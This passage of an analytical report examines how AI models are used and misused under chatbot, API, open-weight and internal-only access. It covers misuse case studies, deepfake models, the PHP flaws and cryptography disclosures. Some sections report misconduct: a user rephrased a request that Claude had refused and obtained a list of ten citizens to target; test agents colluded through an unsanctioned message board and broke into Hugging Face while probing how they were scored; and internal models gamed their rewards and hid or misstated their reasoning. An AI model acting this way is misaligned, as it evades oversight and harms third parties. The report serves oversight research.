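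This fits the theory that a more varied group of users tries more varied things. But part of the change came from programmers moving their work from the chatbot to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose requests count as API traffic. Individuals also use Claude Code, so the API figures include more than business use.

The best hint of new applications in the API data is that two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share between November and February. One was finding and emailing potential customers, and the other was watching financial markets and proposing trades. Neither activity is new, but handing all of it to a language model may be. It isn't clear from the published figures whether businesses invented these uses or automated something people had first tried in a chat window.

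How often people do something is also a poor guide to how much it matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a study of 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis was the most common activity, making up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. But scientists who answered a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher in importance to their results. A conversation that gave a biologist a good hypothesis would count no more in the logs than one that fixed the labels on a chart.

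### Open models and their modified versions

Nobody sees all the traffic to an open-weight model, but some of it passes through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models, both open and closed. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. *2025 AI Ecosystem*, a summary of the study, reports that open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. More than half of the open-weight tokens were used for creative role-playing, and programming was the next largest use.

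AI Dungeon's players were already using GPT-3 for role-playing in 2020, though its weights were not public. Players may have later preferred open models because those models were cheaper or had fewer restrictions. If so, open weights helped people continue a known use more than they helped anyone discover it.

Token shares also exaggerate uses that involve long conversations. In Anthropic's June 2026 data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation took about a fifth as many, so one app counts as much as about 15 explanations. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they can easily switch to a cheaper model. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz cites a later snapshot in which open models handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, but notes that the service "is not the whole AI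 economy".

The other main source of evidence is Hugging Face, where people publish models and modified versions of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models there and connected originals to the versions others had made from them. Some of these family trees are very large. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from an original, so people build on one another's changes.

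A modified version of a model proves that somebody had the weights and thought a change was worth making, but not that the change worked, that anyone used the result or that the purpose was new. Many people modify a model only to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Download counts don't reliably measure use either, because one company may download the same file many times, and a person who downloads a model may never run it.

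The descriptions people publish with their models could help, but they are often poor. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training data. The family-tree study found that descriptions get shorter as people modify models, and more often consist of templates or automatically generated text. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that found better documentation for the 1,000 most downloaded models than for the 1,000 least downloaded. New applications probably start with obscure models, and researchers know least about those.

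Counts of modified versions can also miss applications. A hospital that trains an open model to summarise its own patient records has good reason not to publish the result. Someone who finds a new use just by writing a better prompt doesn't need to modify the model.

### Employees or managers

Surveys might show whether new uses of AI at work start with employees or with their managers. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. But only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

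The two surveys don't establish that many employees started using AI before their employers did, though that may well be true. Large companies are more likely to use new technology and also employ more people. If the quarter of businesses that use AI employed half of all workers, the figures would roughly match even if no employee had started before their employer. The surveys also asked different questions. In 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and a manager could truthfully answer no even if half the staff used ChatGPT to write emails.

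McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This would fit employees finding uses that saved them time but that nobody built into the company's operations. It would also fit many disappointing projects that managers had ordered.

ChatGPT's records provide stronger evidence of use that employers don't control. The 716 million work messages a day in June 2025 all came from consumer plans, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded the plans that OpenAI sells to organisations. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the study, describes consumer plans as accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. Some belong to freelancers and business owners, and some employers no doubt know about the use and approve, but the amount of work done on personal accounts is still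 large.

The share of consumer ChatGPT messages about work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Companies may have bought business plans for staff who had been using their own accounts, which would remove that work from the consumer figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer plans. The users could be nurses and doctors trying something their hospitals haven't bought yet, though OpenAI doesn't identify them.

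People also experiment in their own time. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about starting a business were most common at weekends. Weekend users of Claude Code did less work on data storage and more on designing AI agents, automated trading and games. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 of its users, and 82% said that AI had widened the scope of the work they could do. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, so the respondents are more like lead users than ordinary employees.

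These surveys ask people whether they use AI and how it affects their work. To find out where applications come from, a survey would have to ask who first suggested a particular use. It would need answers from both the employee and the manager, since each might claim the idea.

### Countries and languages

Free access has widened the group of people who might discover new applications. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, user numbers had grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in less developed countries. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share.

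These are growth rates, which look most impressive in places that started with hardly any users. OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person better shows the remaining gap. In early 2026, Haiti and the Dominican Republic each rose nine places, the largest gains, but Haiti still ranked only 82nd.

Claude's use, by contrast, has become slightly more concentrated. The 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. Claude also has a free version, so offering a product for free does not guarantee that use will even out across countries.

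The people who use a model in a country may not be representative of its population. Anthropic finds that early adopters often have technical, high-value uses, and that they still dominate in poorer countries where few people use Claude. A programmer in Lagos may use it for much the same things as one in London. The more local uses that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found are more likely to appear once teachers, shopkeepers and religious leaders also use the model.

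*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that modified versions of models tend to go from supporting several languages to supporting only English, even though open weights ought to help speakers of smaller languages by letting anyone train a model further on text that its developer ignored. This finding relies on the descriptions and labels attached to the models, and someone who trains a model on English text may label it English even if it can still write Swahili. One good Swahili model could also matter a lot to the people who need it without visibly affecting a trend across 1.86 million models.

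### From a customer's demonstration to a standard use

In 2020, Sharif Shameem demonstrated that GPT-3 could make web pages from plain-language descriptions, and by 2021 OpenAI had taken up this use. In Anthropic's usage records for August 2025, developing and debugging the visible parts of web applications accounted for about 6% of API traffic. By June 2026, Anthropic was counting apps and websites among more than 30 kinds of output that people get from Claude.

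The June data also suggest that people still use models as in Shameem's demonstration, describing what they want in simple words and leaving the technical work to the model. Anthropic estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each request and each response. For apps and websites, the response required 1.7 more years than the request, compared with about one more year for all outputs, though part of this gap may be due to casual typing. Websites are also among the outputs for which users leave the most decisions to Claude.

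OpenAI's published categories would not show any of this, because a request for a web page would presumably count as computer programming, along with every other request for code. Nobody would know from the logs alone that a customer had publicised the idea before OpenAI did, because the published studies start years later, when making web pages with AI was already routine.

### What enterprise-only access would have changed

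If OpenAI had offered ChatGPT only to business customers, most of the people who were sending it about 1.9 billion non-work messages a day in June 2025 would have needed another way to reach a model. Judging by Anthropic's comparison, educational use would have fallen the most.

Some of these people would have reached the model through other companies' products, as AI Dungeon's players did with GPT-3. A tutoring company, for example, could have built a product for students. Enterprise-only access would therefore have most limited the uses that no business expected to make money from, such as helping someone in Brazil understand a verse of scripture. It might also have delayed uses at work, if employees first learned what a model could do from their personal accounts.

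The size of these losses is unknown. Anthropic's API customers are a poor stand-in for businesses in a world without public chatbots, because their staff can use those chatbots at home and read about what other people have done with them. If only businesses had access, they would have fewer ideas to copy. API customers also differ from consumers in what they pay, what software they use and why they use the model, so the gap between 12% and 4% for education doesn't measure the effect of access.

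The companies could produce much better evidence from records they already have. They could take uses that are common now, search old logs for the earliest examples, and check whether these came from free accounts, paying individuals or businesses. Outsiders might be able to design the study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups chose their own questions and Anthropic collected the data. Searching old logs would still miss discoveries that never became popular and any made in conversations that users have since deleted.

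## Records of misuse under different kinds of access

Companies that host models have strong reasons to search their logs for criminals, but little reason to search for the first person who found a clever use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish accounts of the people they catch, and some accounts describe harmful uses that the developer had not expected. They are much less helpful for comparing ways of releasing a model, because a company can count only the misuse it detects, and nobody keeps such a record for downloaded models.

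### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published 21 months after the first customers got access to GPT-3, compares the misuse the company had prepared for with the misuse it saw. OpenAI had expected people to write misleading political content with GPT-3 and malicious software with Codex, a related model for writing code. It stopped hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 in many other ways, such as writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

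OpenAI based at least one precaution on a mistaken prediction about misuse. It limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

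OpenAI had aimed its detection systems at political content and malware, so it was most likely to catch those kinds of misuse. That makes it more credible that other kinds really were common. But OpenAI gave no figures for each kind, and professional propagandists may have hidden better than medical spammers. Some propagandists may never have applied for access, since customers had to join a waiting list for most of this period.

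The original predictions also look more accurate now than they did in 2022. Four of the seven operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) were covert influence campaigns. Malware was the most common request in a large set of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. GPT-3 may have been too weak to help a professional hacker much.

A list of dangers drawn up before release can therefore include what people will eventually try and still be wrong about what they will do first, or how often. Even if testers had thought of medical spam, they could not have found out how many people would want to send it. To learn that, OpenAI needed users with their own motives, but apparently not the whole public, since it learned much of this while it was still choosing its customers.

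### Who misuses hosted models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-backed spies, criminals seeking money, spyware companies, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Some had few resources. One Chinese-speaking group, which targeted roughly fifty organisations, included two undergraduates. A single consultant used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of Mali's mobile networks.

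OpenAI's recent cases include more attempts to influence opinion. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, one of which wrote comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up to influence politics in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they wrote much of its published material without AI.

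Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so this isn't a random sample either. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to help develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a later and usually more serious stage of an attack.

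Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

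Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain the difference, but limited access and timing may too. Only approved users had access to Mythos, and Fable had been public for barely two months of the period the report covers. Investigators also need time to notice a pattern, so a campaign that began in August might not have made it into a September report.

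### How the companies noticed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented the work as civilian, but the research was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators followed up and found a reseller getting around the company's regional restrictions. After Claude refused some requests, the reseller sent them to other companies' models with looser safeguards.

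The scientists may not have intended harm, and Anthropic does not allege that they did. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help people develop vaccines. This makes misuse hard to count, because two companies could disagree about whether the same conversation qualifies.

Other operations look suspicious only when someone looks at many requests together. A procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are all ordinary office work, but the requests were part of an effort to get around European export controls. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group developing software for attack drones, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

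The safeguards failed in some cases that Anthropic eventually caught. When a user linked to Chinese state security asked for a report on suppressing unrest, Claude refused. The user rephrased the request and got guidance naming ten private citizens to target. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

Criminals can also hide behind legitimate customers by stealing their API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the company hosting the model. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Vetted access has the same problem, since a criminal who steals an approved customer's key avoids the vetting. Anthropic has seen groups target AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to try to reach restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal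 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Old crimes with fewer people

Most of the misuse in these reports is familiar crime, spying or propaganda, done with AI in less time or by fewer people. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, says that up to January 2025 attackers used Google's Gemini mostly to be more productive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found people adding AI to their existing methods. One example was a criminal network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to run its scams with fewer errors. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

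Making a crime much easier can change who commits it. Anthropic describes a user aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude translated their replies as they arrived. Intelligence services have always recruited informants, but this person could not have held those conversations alone. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports a similar concern about attackers with few resources.

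Some uses seem new. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers had begun using malware that relies on AI and can change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. This was the first such case Google had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Stealing access to AI models is also a new crime, since it could not have existed before there were valuable models.

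The clearest example of a harmful discovery by outsiders was reported by Anthropic in November 2025. A suspected state-sponsored group had built a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out much of a spying campaign by itself. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used 30 standard attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. The difference was that the scaffold let the model carry out one technique after another and decide what to do next.

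By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that did something similar. The method had spread in less than a year. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, the model already had the ability and outsiders found a better way to elicit it. It is unclear how many later attackers copied the first group and how many had the idea independently. In one case of independent discovery, two Iranian surveillance units that shared no staff or code used Claude to solve the same problems with a government database system.

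### How better monitoring can look like more abuse

Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. More reports from developers would not necessarily fix this, because the number of cases depends on how hard each developer looks. Suppose three models have a million users each, with these invented figures:

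| | Hosted, good monitoring | Hosted, poor monitoring | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing the model | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share the developer detects | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Cases the developer detects | 600 | 300 | 0 |

The first model has a third as many abusers as either of the others, but in the last row it appears to have twice as much abuse as the second, and the third appears to have none. If the first company is also the most willing to publish its cases, the comparison is even more misleading.

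Dividing the number of detected misuse cases by the detection rate would give the total number of cases, but companies do not know how many abusers they miss. They could estimate the detection rate by paying testers to pose as criminals and counting how many are caught. That estimate would probably be too high, because real criminals have more practice at hiding.

The same problem affects comparisons over time, including the rise in the higher-risk share of banned accounts from 33% to 56%. Suppose there were always 1,000 higher-risk and 1,000 low-risk abusers. If Anthropic caught 250 of the first group and 500 of the second, a third of the banned accounts would be higher-risk. If its systems improved and it caught 640 and 500, the share would be 56%, even though the abusers had not changed. Better detection could easily explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because detection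 of higher-risk users would have to become more than twice as good.

One company's records also leave out whatever an attacker does elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one operation may use different models at different stages. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and also ran another model on a private network. Anthropic could see the researcher's requests to Claude, but nobody outside that network could see what the other model was doing. If Claude had refused everything, the researcher might have moved more of the work to the private model, and Anthropic's records would have shown less misuse.

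Evidence from victims avoids some of these problems, because a company that investigates a break-in can find traces of the attack whichever model the attacker used. But the traces may not show which model that was, or whether the attacker used AI at all.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Image models are a rare case in which open weights left a visible record of misuse. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It kept the model on its own servers, filtered requests and admitted people from a waiting list. By late August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a similar model from Stability AI. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks later. It said in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that it had more than 1.5 million users and that learning from real use had helped it improve its filters.

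Stable Diffusion's users could remove its safety filter and train the model further on photographs of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two websites where people share modified models and found almost 35,000 made to produce deepfake images of identifiable people. Stable Diffusion was one of the main models users had modified. Users had downloaded the deepfake models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Some depicted celebrities, and others depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

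No equivalent count exists for DALL-E 2, whose users could not retrain it or pass on altered copies. The comparison is therefore good evidence that open weights made a particular kind of abuse possible, but weaker evidence about the total harm from each model. Many of the counted models' descriptions suggested a sexual purpose, but not every deepfake is sexual. The count also leaves out models that people kept to themselves. It probably undercounts victims who aren't famous the most, because somebody who makes fake images of a classmate has little reason to upload the model.

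### Harm compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that studies of open models should measure marginal risk, the additional risk compared with closed models or older technology. A count of deepfake models does not measure this, because it does not show how much harm would have happened anyway. They say a study should identify who might misuse a model and how, how large the risk already is, and what defences exist. It should then give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven studies they examined left out at least part of this. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they did not establish that open models had increased it.

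Fake sexual images were a substantial risk before open models. People had used Photoshop to make them for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judge the marginal risk of open models to be considerable, because once somebody has made a model of a particular person, people with no expertise can use it. Many image models can run on a laptop or phone, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues recommend cracking down on the specially made models and the images instead.

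In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in doing this, and they noted that older tools already existed and that defenders could use the models too. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much less safe now that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build working attacks.

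How much a model appears to add also depends on what a study compares it with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of practical biological knowledge on which the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so gpt-oss added little on this test, though it would have added a lot if no such open models had existed. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

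Marginal risk is still the right measure for a known danger, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that this gap is serious, since even a careful study of the marginal risk of political disinformation would have missed medical spam.

### The PHP flaws and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, outside researchers used commercial models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that they had been auditing the code with models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's maintainers published emergency fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws had already leaked. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's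 *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is mildly encouraging about broad access to such models. The people who found the flaws reported them, and PHP is the sort of software for which a central fix helps defenders, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued. But five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may leave no obvious signs. The precautions also had drawbacks, and may partly explain why nothing worse happened.

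It is unclear whether narrower access would have been better. Vetted researchers could have audited PHP with the same models, and attackers would have had fewer tools once the news leaked. But the flaws might have stayed in the code until somebody less responsible found them. Nobody has published evidence of how many groups were already looking for them.

Two days after the PHP fixes, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had tried to reduce misuse beforehand by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model therefore failed twice as much of the test. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement.

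A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what the filtered-out training data would have taught it. Filtering also works only against misuse the developer has anticipated, but users cannot turn it off as easily as they can remove a separate safety filter. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with the data and enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in without Moonshot finding out.

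## What outsiders learn about models that are never released

Under closed deployment, outsiders can't see what people do with a model, so they have to rely on information that gets out. In 2026 they learned a surprising amount about unreleased models from announcements, incident reports and employees who talked to journalists. But most of it came from people inside the companies, who decided when to share it and what to leave out.

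Outsiders can learn about a product on sale from several independent sources, such as user complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal use produces none of these. Staff may also use a different version of the model, such as a "helpful-only" one that complies with any request, and they may let it change code or start training runs. Someone who has tested the public version may therefore know little about what the model does inside the company.

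### Proofs that anyone can check

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros lie on one particular line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. By early 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the other zeros. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

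Anthropic published Claude's paper along with a shorter note for specialists and a computer-checkable proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. But none of this gave much warning of what came next. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Even showing that 100% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis would not have proved it, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage.

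On 20 November, 102 days later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a more general version of it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) quotes Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem who had read the August paper, as saying he "really did not see this coming at all". If he could not tell how far the model was from a proof, other outsiders were unlikely to, and Anthropic may not have known either.

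Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to millions of lines of code and would fill more than 250,000 pages. There was no conventional paper yet, and Alpöge said he had not mastered all the mathematics himself. Anyone with the right software could therefore confirm that the proof worked, even though nobody could yet properly explain it.

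Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude, according to Mills's Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Other mathematicians can build on the theorem, but they can't give that model another problem, whereas any subscriber could give one to the model that solved Erdős problem 1196. They also can't find out how often the unreleased model fails, or how much the result depended on Alpöge's guidance. The same limits apply to an unreleased OpenAI model that Mills says helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

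As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic must have had the model for some time before the announcement. The announcement came the day after the company's stock market debut. Alpöge had consulted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, beforehand and accepted that people might view the timing cynically.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic made two sets of findings about cryptography public within a week, in very different ways. One set, published on 30 November, was about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed this work to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government before publishing it. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but reduced its long-term confidence in this kind of cryptography. Experts could examine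 the argument for themselves, and some objected that useful quantum computers are still years away.

The other findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December, concern cryptography that currently protects the internet. Knowledge of these findings spread in stages.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Some time before December | The US government | The weaknesses that the companies reported |
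| By 2 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough to call the matter urgent, though it could not share the details |
| 2 December | The public, from US agencies | AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, through classified channels | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
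| 3 December | The public, from the British agency | The discovery was separate from the lattice research |
| 5 December | The public, from the companies | Each company had found weaknesses separately, in the underlying mathematics, with unreleased models |

For three days, the public knew that something was wrong but not who had found it or how serious it was. At first it wasn't clear whether the American agencies meant the lattice research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, ruled this out but would not name the algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes increasingly dire speculation in the meantime, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being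 vulnerable.

The people who had been told more could not easily calm the public. *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who confirmed that the company had been briefed and urged people not to underestimate the news. He told followers to assume the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, then fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900. Cryptographers said the danger might be overstated, but those without the details could not prove it.

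Later reports narrowed the possibilities but did not settle them. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break a standard widely used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites an Axios report that the companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) a more worrying assessment than their public one, which was that there was no immediate threat. Both assessments could be right if an attack would need far more computing power than attackers have.

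Withholding the methods still seems sensible. Organisations can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, by moving to the new standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say rely on different mathematics. But the move is slow. Both companies plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, while British guidance gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing the methods now would give attackers years to use them against systems that hadn't moved.

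Without the details, outsiders have to trust others' judgement of how urgent this is. The companies are also keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't work out how long the government knew before the public did, or how far behind other developers are. Rediscovering the weaknesses with a public model may be harder too, because both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

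### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. As the victim, Hugging Face probably has its own evidence of what happened, but a victim's records usually show what an intruder did without explaining why.

Much of the explanation came from the evaluation group METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR could hardly have established this without OpenAI's internal records.

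Other details came from OpenAI. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that had built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack. The lawsuit may reveal more, because a court can order a company to produce internal documents.

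Readers learn much more about the incident from METR's report than they would have from a company announcement. But if they doubt METR's explanation of the agents' motives, they can't check it by giving the same models a similar test.

A few outsiders have examined internal systems more directly, but only because the companies let them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

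### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

A developer that uses its own model for research can also end up competing with its customers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

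Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic had suggested.

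Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by the most obvious routes. That would still leave open Mestre's question about how much people guided the search. The two groups may also have found the same system independently, which would be unsurprising if they were looking for similar things in similar data.

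The best evidence would be the instructions Anthropic gave the agents, the agents' logs and the records of who had access to the Copenhagen team's conversations. Anthropic controls most or all of this. An independent auditor could inspect it without publishing either side's research, and the auditor's findings would be more convincing than another statement from the company.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute after it announced in September that an AI model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Straits Times reported that the argument over credit centred on Alpöge, who had worked on related problems with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

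These disputes could affect discovery even if both companies behaved properly. A scientist with a valuable unpublished idea may not discuss it with a hosted model, or may use an open-weight model on a private computer instead. The developer would then learn less about how scientists use its best models, and the scientist might have to use a weaker one.

### Whether the best models will stay inside

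Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models gamed their training rewards, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

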